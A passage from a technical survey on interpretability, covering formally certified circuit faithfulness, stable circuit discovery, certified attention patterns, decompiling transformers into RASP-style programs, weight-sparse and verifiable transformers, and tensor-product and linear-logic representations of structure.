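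For patching robustness, the full-network half runs on z, which can be anything in Z, while the circuit half runs on x. Extra connections copy the full network's activations into the places the circuit leaves empty. A three-part version lets the input and the patching values vary at the same time.

The search for a circuit is greedy. It starts with the whole network and works back from the output, trying to remove one component at a time. It removes a component only if the verifier proves that what remains stays within δ.

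### Results on four image networks

Hadad and colleagues ran this search with α-β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on four small networks. The components were neurons in one network and filters in the others (a filter detects the same small pattern anywhere in an image). They searched for a separate circuit for each batch of three images and allowed every pixel to change slightly. For comparison, they repeated the search but checked each removal only on the three unaltered images.

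The table gives average circuit sizes for input robustness. The column "Sampled circuits that pass" shows how many of the circuits found without the verifier were robust when the verifier checked them afterwards.

| Task | Components | Sampled circuit | Certified circuit | Sampled circuits that pass | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19% | 10 minutes |
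| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 47% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 28% | 17 minutes |
| Steering from runway images | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 10% | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits pass by construction, so their size is more informative. Certification added only about one to three components on average, but it took thousands of times longer than the sampled search, which finished in less than a second. The comparison somewhat favors the verifier, because the sampled search used no altered images. A search that also tried random or deliberately chosen alterations would probably have done better.

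The pass rates also depend on what counts as agreement. For the three classifiers, the test compares only the score of the correct class, so a certified circuit could still give another class a higher score. Hadad and colleagues tried two other criteria on the digit network:

- If the circuit only has to keep the correct digit sufficiently far ahead of the runner-up, 73% of sampled circuits pass, and certified circuits average 12 neurons.
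- If all ten scores have to stay within a tolerance of 4, only 6% of sampled circuits pass, and certified circuits average 28 of the 34 neurons.

Larger ranges have a similar effect. When each pixel of a digit could change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the certified circuits grew to 29 neurons on average, and no sampled circuit passed. For the runway images, doubling the range from 0.005 to 0.01 left an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit. That circuit is nearly the whole network, so proving it faithful reveals little about which parts matter.

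For patching robustness, 38–58% of the circuits found with zero patching passed, depending on the network, as did 33–63% of those found with average values. These figures exclude cases where the verifier ran out of time, which made up 31% of all cases for the small photographs.

The patching guarantee is weaker than it sounds because Z is a small box around the image, so the borrowed activations are close to the ones the network would have computed anyway. If the box shrank to a single point, they would be identical, and even an empty circuit would pass. This helps explain why certified digit circuits averaged only 11 neurons for a box of size 0.005 but 23 for a box of size 0.05. In ordinary patching experiments, researchers often borrow activations from a clearly different input, such as a sentence with other names, and a small box does not cover those.

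### Four kinds of minimality

Researchers generally prefer small circuits, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that receives two bits, x₁ and x₂, and has six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, and any value XORed with itself gives 0. The network XORs all six components. v₂ cancels with v₃ and v₄ cancels with v₅, so the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful here if XORing its components also gives x₂ on all four possible inputs.

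| Kind of minimality | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example | Why it isn't minimal in the next sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks it | {v₁, v₆} | v₆ is unnecessary |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} | v₂ and v₃ can go together |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v₂, v₄} | {v₁} is smaller |
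| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v₁} | |

The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit, {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}, is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five components breaks the circuit. The example therefore doesn't show how quasi-minimal and locally minimal circuits differ.

The greedy search would return this circuit. It can remove v₆ but none of the other components, whatever order it tries them in, so it stops with five components although one would be enough. The same thing can happen in a ReLU network. If three units compute ReLU(x), −ReLU(x) and x, their sum is x. Removing any one of them changes the output for positive x, so the search keeps all three, although the third alone computes x.

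A single pass of the greedy search needs one check per component. Repeating the pass until nothing changes guarantees local minimality, but the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of components. A binary search needs about six checks for 34 neurons but guarantees only quasi-minimality.

### When greedy search is enough

One greedy pass does guarantee a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks it. The XOR network lacks this property, since {v₁} is faithful and {v₁, v₂} is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic under three conditions:

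- The check covers input and patching robustness together.
- The patching range includes the input range.
- Activations can be mixed freely. If some components take their values from one input and the rest from another, there must be a third input on which the network produces exactly that combination.

Without the mixing condition, adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. Suppose two hidden units hold x and −x, and the network adds them, so its output is always 0. If both units are patched with their values from another input x′, the output is still 0, so the empty circuit is perfectly faithful. If the circuit contains the first unit and only the second is patched, the output is x − x′, which can be far from 0. The mixing condition fails here because no input makes both units equal 1.

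Ordinary deep networks do not meet the condition either. The first layer's values determine the second layer's, so first-layer values from one image and second-layer values from another are almost never compatible. The condition could hold only if the later layers did not vary over the range. The digit network has two hidden layers, so the theorem almost certainly does not cover it.

Monotonicity would also make it possible to find the smallest faithful circuit without trying every subset of components (about 17 billion subsets for 34 neurons). The method looks for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the full network's behaviour. Under monotonicity, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. The smallest group that contains a member of every known blocking set therefore gives a lower bound on circuit size. If the known blocking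 sets are {a, b} and {b, c}, for example, that group is b alone. If the group is itself faithful, it is the smallest circuit.

Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 images of digits, using blocking sets of up to three neurons. No circuit was smaller than its lower bound, and some greedy circuits matched it. We would expect these results if monotonicity held, but they do not prove that the bounds are valid for this network.

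### Certifying the discovery procedure

Researchers usually find a circuit from a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles. Replacing a few photographs can change the circuit, so it may partly reflect the choice of photographs. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit on how much such replacements can change the circuit.

The method deletes each example with probability p, runs a circuit-finding algorithm on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component in the circuit if the share of runs that select it is reliably above a threshold τ, and certifies the component as outside the circuit if the share that reject it is above τ. Otherwise, it leaves the component undecided and excludes it from the circuit.

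Suppose someone replaces r of the examples. With probability pʳ, random deletion removes all r of them, and the algorithm sees the same data as it would have seen before. The vote for a component can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. A vote that started above τ is still a majority if τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½, which gives

r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p.

The same limit applies to adding and deleting examples. For images, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. One replacement can lower a vote from 95% to 55%, which is still a majority, but two could lower it to 31%, so the guarantee covers only a single change. The true vote is estimated from 1,000 runs, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

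Their theorem states that a certified decision stays the same after r changes, but the proof shows something slightly weaker, that the majority stays the same. A 55% vote is still a majority but is below the 95% threshold, so a second run could leave the component undecided and drop it from the circuit.

On GPT-2 small, the guarantee covers between 8 and 59 changes, depending on the task. The higher figures require deleting 99% of the examples for each run of the algorithm. Each task has 100 prompts, so a run uses one prompt on average.

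The method produces smaller circuits than the underlying algorithm. For a standard image classifier, the best certified circuits used 34% of the channels on average, compared with 70% for the algorithm's circuits. On three language tasks, the certified circuits matched the algorithm's accuracy with 38–75% fewer connections. Certification also takes little time, at about 2.4 seconds per image class instead of 1 second.

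But a stable circuit need not be faithful, because an algorithm that ignored the examples and always returned the same ten neurons would be perfectly stable. On a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the full network classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%. A faithful circuit would have made the same mistakes as the network. The test also favours circuits biased towards one answer, because it tries each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on crocodiles.

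The theorem does not establish Anani and colleagues' conclusion that their circuits "provably reflect the concept". They have some evidence for it from inspecting neurons. For digital watches, the undecided neurons responded mostly to things like hands and wrists, while the certified ones responded to watch faces. But the wrist neurons might well have been certified too if nearly every photograph had shown a wrist.

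### Attention in a neighbourhood

Zhang and colleagues test whether the same token keeps the most attention under small changes to the input vectors. They also bound the total attention that a chosen group of tokens receives and how evenly a head spreads its attention, but they don't compare a circuit with its network.

The proofs use the fact that attention weights sum to 1. Suppose a verifier finds that the first of three weights lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. The lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token must get the most attention. Without the constraint on the sum, these ranges would allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5.

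The table shows how often they could certify that the same token keeps the most attention. A search for counterexamples gives a rough upper limit on how often it actually does.

| Model | Weights | Layer | Largest change allowed | Certified | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | 1,218 | First | 0.02 | 85% | 85% |
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | Second | 0.002 | 93% | 95% |
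| GPT-2 small | 124 million | First | 0.001 | 70% | 73% |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | Second | 0.001 | 48% | 78% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | Second | 0.0005 | 41% | 91% |

The results beyond the first layer depend on an error estimated from samples, and at least one set appears to include false certificates. On a toy model with four layers, the search found counterexamples to 8 of 40 attention claims in the last layer, so at most 32 could be true, but the method certified 34. If both figures refer to the same 40 claims, at least two certificates are wrong, although Zhang and colleagues report that their searches never found a counterexample to a certified claim.

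The neighbourhoods are also tiny. A change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the neighbourhood of a sentence contains no other sentence. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues instead covered all mixtures of five paraphrases of the same length, a range up to 3,500 times as wide. Of two heads in BERT-tiny that had passed every test in the small neighbourhood, one now kept its main target in 43–57% of cases, depending on the paraphrases, and the other in 0–57%.

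A head's stability doesn't show what role it plays. In GPT-2 small, one of the two "repeated words" heads could almost never be certified, but two heads in the same layer without that label were certified together on all 60 sentences, even when the allowed change was twice as large.

Stable attention can be a sign that a head contributes little. Zhang and colleagues trained a two-head toy model on a task that required it to find a repeated token and shift its attention with the input. One head's main target was certifiably stable in 97% of cases and the other's in 72%. Over 20 training runs, removing the more stable head left an average accuracy under attack of 84.5%, compared with 78.5% after removing a head selected using a standard gradient measure.

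### What the guarantees cover

The word "certified" refers to a different set of cases in each of these methods:

| Guarantee | Covers every | Holds fixed | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input robustness | Input in small boxes around chosen images | Patching values | Other images and other patching values |
| Patching robustness | Set of activations produced by inputs in a range | The chosen images | Changes to the images |
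| Stable discovery | Set of examples within r changes of the original | The network and the algorithm | Whether the circuit matches the network |
| Stable attention | Set of input vectors within a small distance | The head and the original text | What the head contributes to the output |

Only the first two are about faithfulness. Proving them separately does not cover cases where the input and the patching value change together, so the three-part encoding is useful. Anani and colleagues point out that methods based on exact verifiers have so far handled only small models, whereas their voting method works with GPT-2. That is an advantage for finding circuits, but it does not make up for the missing comparison with the network.

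### Circuits without a readable meaning

Even a faithful and very small circuit may not explain anything. The certificate for a digit circuit lists about 16 neurons and bounds a difference in scores near three images. It does not describe what any of the neurons computes, and the list may differ for three other images.

Finding a minimal circuit does not establish the network's mechanism either. In the XOR network, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} are both faithful on every input but share no components. {v₁} copies x₂, while {v₂, v₄} recovers it from x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂. From the smallest circuit, {v₁}, one might conclude that the network only reads x₂, but the full network also computes several other values and cancels them out.

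In one run on the digit network, the search for the smallest circuit certified a circuit with no components. When every component is patched, the output is the full network's output on another input from the range. An empty circuit therefore passes whenever the correct digit's score varies by no more than δ across the range. Hadad and colleagues left this case out of their results, but the certificate was valid under their definition. It showed only that the score hardly changed and did not explain how the network recognised the digit.

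A certified circuit may also include some components only because of the range of inputs that the proof has to cover. For a photograph of a bird, the certified circuit had one more filter in its first layer than the sampled circuit. The filters in both circuits picked up parts of the bird's outline. The extra filter responded strongly to the area below the bird, where most of the artificial noise was. Hadad and colleagues suggest that it may stabilise the signal there. If so, the filter is in the circuit because the proof has to hold under noise, and anyone who looked for its role in recognising birds would be misled.

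## Can a trained network be rewritten as a verifiable program?

A program describes what each step computes, which a certified list of components does not. Computer scientists also have long experience proving properties of programs. But rewriting a transformer as a program requires a language whose operations match those of a transformer.

### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced such a language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). A RASP program works on lists that have one entry for each token. It starts with the tokens themselves and their positions, and builds new lists with three kinds of operation:

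- Elementwise operations change each entry separately, as an MLP does.
- "Select" compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, like an attention pattern.
- "Aggregate" averages the values at the marked positions, like the output of an attention head.

This short program computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x    = 1 if tokens == "x" else 0
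earlier = select(indices, indices, <=)
share   = aggregate(earlier, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second makes each position select itself and all earlier positions, and the third averages the selected values, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. RASP has no loops that run longer on some inputs than on others, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

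*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. It gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream. The compiled model for the share of x's has 14 numbers in its residual stream, 12 for the input and one each for `is_x` and `share`. Some newer languages that compile to operations on vectors also have types. Compiled models are useful for testing circuit-finding methods because the right circuit is known in advance. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) uses models derived from compiled ones for such tests.

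### From weights back to code

Recovering a program from trained weights is much harder. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first translate the transformer exactly into a program, then prune the result heavily. Their dialect of RASP, D-RASP, averages with the same graded weights as real attention, whereas RASP only marks positions as selected or not. They prove that every GPT-2-style transformer has a D-RASP program with the same outputs, provided that a linear operation can replace each layer normalisation.

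The translation tracks where each part of the residual stream came from. At the start, the stream is the sum of a token part and a position part. An attention head compares the streams at two places, so it makes four comparisons: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The program has a separate line for each comparison and then averages the tokens and the positions separately. Most of its variables therefore refer to tokens or positions, whereas a single number in the residual stream usually has no clear meaning.

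The resulting program can be very long. If a model has four heads per layer and each MLP is split into one function per variable, every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. Each head also compares every variable with every other. A one-layer model becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

Huang and colleagues therefore attach a trainable switch to each part of the program, or at first to groups of parts, and turn off as many parts as they can while keeping the outputs similar. They then try to replace the remaining learned matrices with standard ones, such as a matrix that checks whether two tokens are equal. The one-layer and four-layer models had both learned to find the most frequent character in a string, and both programs shrink to three lines. The first line computes the share of each character, the second turns the shares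 into scores, and the third turns the scores into probabilities.

Another model tracks brackets nested up to four deep, although averaging gives it only proportions, not counts. Its program uses the marker at the start of the text, which occurs exactly once, as a unit of measurement. After three opening brackets and one closing bracket, opening brackets make up 3/5 of the text, closing brackets 1/5 and the marker 1/5. The difference between the two brackets' shares is 2/5, twice the marker's share, so the depth is 2. The program allows another opening bracket only if this difference is less than four times the marker's share.

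### Which models can be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained small models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They count a decompilation as successful if the program and the model agree at every relevant position on at least 90% of random inputs.

| Kind of task | Tasks | A model generalises to longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 11 | 8 | 8 |
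| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

The eight algorithmic successes include sorting, counting and copying a list without repeats. The three failures are copying a string with repeats, binary addition, and deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s. No model that failed on longer inputs could be decompiled. Partway through training, one copying model was 99.9% accurate at the training lengths but 81% accurate on the longest inputs, and decompilation failed. By the end of training, its accuracy on the longest inputs was 99%, and decompilation worked.

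Huang and colleagues conclude that models which generalise to longer inputs often contain a short program, while the others probably rely on tangled heuristics. The test is somewhat unfair to models that don't generalise, because the program has to reproduce a model's answers at lengths where many of those answers are wrong. When the program only had to match at the training lengths, the method worked for some of these models but still failed for others. It also failed on five formal languages where the models generalised well, because those models needed the nonlinear part of layer normalisation, which the translation leaves out.

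The final programs also come without proofs. The theorem covers the full translation under an exact assumption about normalisation, but researchers read a pruned version, which they have compared with the model only on samples. A property proved of the pruned program could fail in the model on inputs where the two disagree. Some lines may still contain a small neural network. In the sorting program, one such line appears to pick out the largest entry in a list. Huang and colleagues inferred this from its behaviour on twelve sample inputs.

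### Putting a program into the network

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, instead changes the network until a solver can check it. Each claim concerns a circuit, a reference program, a declared domain of prompts and a few allowed answers. For example, the circuit might only have to choose between a single and a double closing quote, and the claim ignores the scores of all other tokens. Somani checks four properties:

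- Functional equivalence: the circuit and the reference program give the same answer on every prompt in the domain.
- Invariance: changes that shouldn't matter, such as different content inside the quotes, do not change the answer.
- Edge necessity: for each connection in the circuit, there is at least one prompt on which removing it changes the answer.
- Robustness: the answer stays the same if every number in the final residual vector changes by up to ε.

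Invariance adds little here, because it follows from equivalence if the reference program ignores the same changes. Robustness is the only property that covers infinitely many cases. Without a final normalisation step, each answer's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual vector plus a constant, so the condition for robustness is simple:

m > ε‖u − v‖₁.

Here m is the chosen answer's lead over the other answer, u and v are the two answers' lists of weights, and ‖u − v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between them. If m is 3 and ‖u − v‖₁ is 200, no change smaller than 0.015 can alter the answer.

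Somani first used a transformer with about 8,000 weights and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. It learned to choose the right closing quote and to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. Each task had 128 possible inputs. The quote circuit had three connections and the bracket circuit six, and the solver verified all four properties for both. But when Somani retrained the same design, the solver could not decide robustness for half of the inputs, because they lay too close to a boundary between two cases in the normalisation step. Removing normalisation solved this problem.

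Attention is also difficult because it multiplies computed values by each other, which solvers handle badly. Somani therefore replaced some heads with short symbolic programs that decide where to attend from the tokens and their positions. These heads still used learned weights to determine what to copy. Retraining restored the model's behaviour, but the model had learned to bypass the programs, so removing them no longer mattered. Training against this made each program matter individually, but the mechanism moved to a later head. Somani had to penalise several kinds of bypass at once and also replace the new head. The final circuits passed all four checks.

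### The GPT-2-scale model

For the larger experiment, Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 small with piecewise-linear attention weights and activation functions, then removed all 25 normalisation steps by fine-tuning. Together, these changes raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 3.134 in an ordinary version to 3.206.

Somani first looked for existing circuits, testing each one on new prompts and adding those prompts to the search data for the next round.

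| Prompts used in the search | Quote circuit, new prompts correct | Bracket circuit, new prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 of 256 | 247 of 256 |
| 512 | 256 of 256 | 255 of 256 |
| 768 | 511 of 512 | 512 of 512 |

The last bracket circuit was perfect on the new prompts, but it had 340 connections and included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly simplifies the model. Task difficulty can't explain this, since both tasks require finding an opening symbol and copying its type. Somani did not verify a bracket circuit at this scale.

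For quotes, Somani combined the 1,280 prompts from the last round into a declared domain, which left none for testing, and replaced two heads with programs. Retraining the whole model eventually produced the right answer on every prompt, but removing both programs again made no difference. This time the bypass already existed in the original model, which answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly without the two heads. Retraining only extended the bypass to the other 24.

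To address this, Somani froze every weight outside the program heads. Removing these heads then removes everything that training changed, so the rest of the model behaves exactly as it did before training. Training therefore can't create a new bypass, although the old one remains. Adjusting only two numbers, one for the strength of each program head, was enough to correct all the answers.

The final circuit needs only one of the two program heads. Its three connections form a chain from the token embeddings to the first MLP, then to the program head, and then to the scores. For any prompt, the program's choice of tokens is fixed and the rest is simple arithmetic. The verifier checked all four properties on all 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds using exact fractions, and the answers are robust to changes of at least 0.015. Removing any connection gives the wrong answer on 640 prompts. This is unsurprising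 in a single chain, because any cut probably blocks information about the quote, and a circuit that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time.

The certificate covers a modified model on a fixed list of prompts. It does not show that the original network used this mechanism, and Somani kept a counterexample from outside the domain. The proof also covers only the circuit, with the rest of the network set to zero. The full modified model also answered all 1,280 prompts correctly, but Somani tested this by running it, not by proof. Without the program heads, it would still be right on 98% of them, so its correct answers do not depend only on the verified circuit.

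Somani points out that running the circuit on every prompt would be enough to compare its answers with the program's. The formal method adds exact arithmetic and the robustness guarantee. Modifying the heads reduced general ability only slightly, raising perplexity, another measure of prediction error, from 24.7 to 25.6.

### Training with few connections

Another way to get a readable model is to train it with very few connections from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

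One circuit closes strings with the right quote using 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP responds to either kind of quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and the second neuron's signal to copy its type. Somani's verified circuit has the same general structure.

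Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If this explanation is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because two open brackets give an average of 0.1 in 20 tokens but only 0.01 in 200. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model makes this mistake, and so do ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than the small size of its circuit, though it isn't a proof.

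The circuits may still be unfaithful. Gao and colleagues isolated them by freezing every other node at its average value, which they acknowledge is an imperfect test. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates their main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the models' real computations. There is more evidence that single weights are readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

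Somani tested proposed explanations of two circuits derived from this work, one for brackets and one for quotes, without changing the circuits. Each explanation was a simple program that agreed with its circuit on all the example data. Somani trained a small ReLU network to imitate each circuit, then used a solver to compare the program with the imitation. The solver proved the bracket program equivalent to the imitation over a bounded set of inputs, but refuted the quote program with the three-symbol input `!"!`.

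Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable, and the researchers could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post by one of the researchers, calls the need to train a new model "a downside of our approach" that they accept because the circuits are so clean.

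### Networks trained to be programs

Some researchers restrict a network even further so that they can print it as code after training. Transformer Programs, for example, gradually replace graded attention choices with discrete ones and can then be written out in Python. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) finds that accuracy can fall during this change. It also shows how readable code can help explain errors. One program correctly counted seven occurrences of a token but gave the wrong answer because seven was not among its possible outputs. *Weights to Code* (2026) uses another design, which replaces each small MLP with a short formula found by search, so the extracted program only approximates the network.

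Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, prove that some of their trained networks are correct. The networks learn rules about families and graphs, such as "x has a father" or "y can be reached from x in at most six steps". They count a network as a success only if they can prove both that a logical formula extracted from it always gives the same answer as the network and that this formula is equivalent to the intended rule.

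The first proof uses bounds like those of a neural-network verifier. In one network for "has a father", the output is always about −8.4 for a person without a father and about 15.4 for a person with one, so its sign gives the answer. The proof must cover families and graphs of any size, and it can because the networks combine information through maximums and capped counts. Each counted object adds about 0.48 to a total that cannot exceed 8. Objects beyond the 17th therefore make no difference, and a finite number of cases covers every size.

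This is a much larger domain than 1,280 prompts, but training often fails to produce a network that passes. Hara and Watanabe succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts on the main tasks and 22 of 40 on auxiliary ones. For reachability within six steps, only 2 of 10 attempts succeeded, and the checker found counterexamples for the other 8. For the rule "x is a sister of y", 6 of the 10 networks made no errors in testing, but only 1 could be proved correct.

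One of the successful networks computes six-step reachability differently from the intended formula. Both combine the earlier rules for two-step and four-step reachability, but in opposite orders. The proof shows that the two orders give the same answer on every finite graph in the domain. The researchers can also see which order the network uses because they extracted its formula, whereas a proof about outputs alone would not reveal this.

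### Building a model or explaining one

Verifying a modified network establishes nothing certain about the original, which matters if people go on using the original. If they use the modified network instead, the certificate applies to the network in use, but they may lose something by switching. Somani's version predicts text nearly as well as the model it came from, so they would lose little on that measure, but it gives a guarantee about only one narrow behaviour. Each further behaviour would need its own program, domain and proof.

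Few people would deploy a sparse model that takes hundreds of times as much compute to run, so its main value is as a guide to ordinary models, and its circuits are only hypotheses about those models. Gao and colleagues tried to strengthen this connection by training a sparse model to match an existing ordinary one, along with maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" signal and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type of quote. A second test had a weaker effect. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) names two ways forward, extracting sparse circuits from ordinary models and making training more efficient.

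Building a checkable model also requires knowing what it should do. Hara and Watanabe give their checker the exact target formula, and Somani needs a reference program. This works for tasks involving quotes and family trees, but nobody has a formula for a good summary or an honest answer. Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be reduced to a short program, but find it more plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks.

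Decompilation needs no target program, so it can uncover a method nobody expected, such as using the start marker to measure bracket depth. It also avoids part of the labeling problem, because a variable such as "the share of opening brackets so far" has an exact definition. A label like "quote detector" is a name researchers chose after looking at examples, and Gao and colleagues found that only some nodes in their quote circuit kept the same meaning across all the training data. A decompiled program could, in principle, become the reference program for a proof like Somani's, but nobody has yet combined the two methods on a language model.

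## Can vectors carry types and derivations?

A program or a proof has parts in definite positions, and swapping two of them can change its meaning. A network's activations are only lists of numbers, so to certify that the network follows a program or a derivation, someone must first specify how such a list represents the parts and their arrangement.

### Fillers and roles

In 1988, the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks seemed to lack a basic property of thought. Anyone who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats, because the two thoughts rearrange the same parts. A network's design does not ensure that if it can handle one of these sentences, it can handle the other. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main positions in the debate. Fodor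 and Pylyshyn held that a network could behave like a symbol system only by implementing one internally, while their opponents held that the success of networks makes symbols unnecessary in theories of the mind.

Giving each word a vector and adding the vectors doesn't preserve the arrangement, because cats + chase + dogs equals dogs + chase + cats. Paul Smolensky, another cognitive scientist, developed a solution called the tensor product representation, which he published in full in 1990. It binds each symbol, called a filler, to a position, called a role. If f is the filler's vector and r is the role's, the bound pair is the matrix frᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is fᵢrⱼ. The whole structure is the sum of its pairs:

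M = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + …

Let the fillers be A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and let the roles be first = (1, 0) and second = (0, 1). Binding A to the first position puts a 1 in the top left corner, and binding B to the second puts a 1 in the bottom right. The two possible pairs are:

```
AB =  1 0        BA =  0 1
      0 1              1 0
```

Unbinding recovers the filler in a role by multiplying the matrix by that role's vector. Multiplying the matrix for BA by (1, 0) gives (0, 1), so B comes first.

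We can interpret the matrix this way only if we know the role vectors. If we swap the two role vectors, the matrix for AB becomes the matrix for BA. A certificate for such a representation must therefore include the role vectors, just as a certificate for network D would have to include its change of coordinates.

The scheme also has no types. It can bind "chase" to the role of subject just as it binds "cats", and nothing in the resulting matrix marks the mistake. A separate type-checker would have to unbind the fillers and check whether each is allowed in its role.

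### Crosstalk and deep trees

Unbinding is this simple only if the role vectors are at right angles. If the second role is (0.6, 0.8) instead, the matrix for AB has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by the first role gives (1, 0.6), which is A plus 0.6 times B. The unwanted B term is called crosstalk.

We can remove it by multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead. The product of this vector with the first role is 1 and with the second is 0, so it recovers exactly (1, 0). Zhang and McCoy (2026) note in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that such vectors always exist if the roles are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. They also show that unbinding is the same kind of calculation as a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations.

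If we add a third role, (0, 1), we have a case of superposition: three roles in two dimensions, which cannot be independent. The second role equals 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the third, so any vector that cancels the first and third also cancels the second, and no multiplication can isolate the second filler.

Derivations make the problem worse because they are trees. A position in a tree is a path, such as "left, then right", and the tensor scheme binds another role vector for each step. If each symbol's filler vector has d numbers and each role vector has 2, a symbol at depth k needs d × 2ᵏ numbers. When d is 100, a symbol at depth 10 needs 102,400 numbers, but the residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 per token.

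A full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 positions at the bottom, but most derivations use only a few of them and leave the rest of the space empty. A linear map can compress the matrix into a shorter vector, but it must send some different matrices to the same vector. Whether a network can recover its derivations from the shorter vectors therefore depends on which derivations occur in practice.

### Parts that are recoverable but unused

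Exact recovery would not fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who argue that the structure of a thought must affect how the mind processes it. An observer may be able to recover a part that has no effect on what the network computes.

If the next layer adds up the four numbers in the matrix, it returns 2 for both AB and BA. Unbinding recovers the order perfectly, but the layer's output doesn't depend on it. Recovering a part doesn't by itself show that a network uses it, but patching can test whether it does.

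### Proofs as linear maps

A tensor product stores a finished expression, while linear logic can also represent the steps of a derivation. A proof in this logic must use each assumption exactly once, unless the assumption is marked "!", which allows reuse. In *Logic and linear algebra*, Murfet (2014) explains how to assign a vector space to each formula and a linear map to each proof.

Suppose a proof of B from A has the matrix P, and a proof of C from B has the matrix Q. Joining them at B gives a proof of C from A whose matrix is the product QP. Composing proofs therefore becomes multiplying matrices, which networks do all the time.

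Reusing an assumption is harder. Murfet's main example is a proof that represents the number 2 by applying a linear map α twice, which gives α². Squaring isn't linear, since doubling α multiplies α² by 4, so Murfet first sends α to a point in a much larger space, where the rest of the calculation is linear. But this space has infinitely many dimensions even if α is a 2-by-2 matrix, so no layer could hold all of it.

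Different proofs can also have the same map. The map for the proof of the number 4 sends α to α⁴. Another proof multiplies 2 by 2, and its map squares α and then squares the result, giving (α²)² = α⁴. A standard procedure called cut-elimination simplifies the second proof into the first by replacing each use of a lemma with the lemma's own proof. Any two proofs related in this way must have the same map, so the map shows the result but not whether it was calculated as 2 × 2 or 1 + 3.

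This is deliberate, since the mathematics aims to treat such proofs as the same. For a certificate of mechanism, however, it means that the map does not determine the derivation. Keeping P and Q as separate layers preserves more information, but the split is not unique either. For any invertible matrix T,

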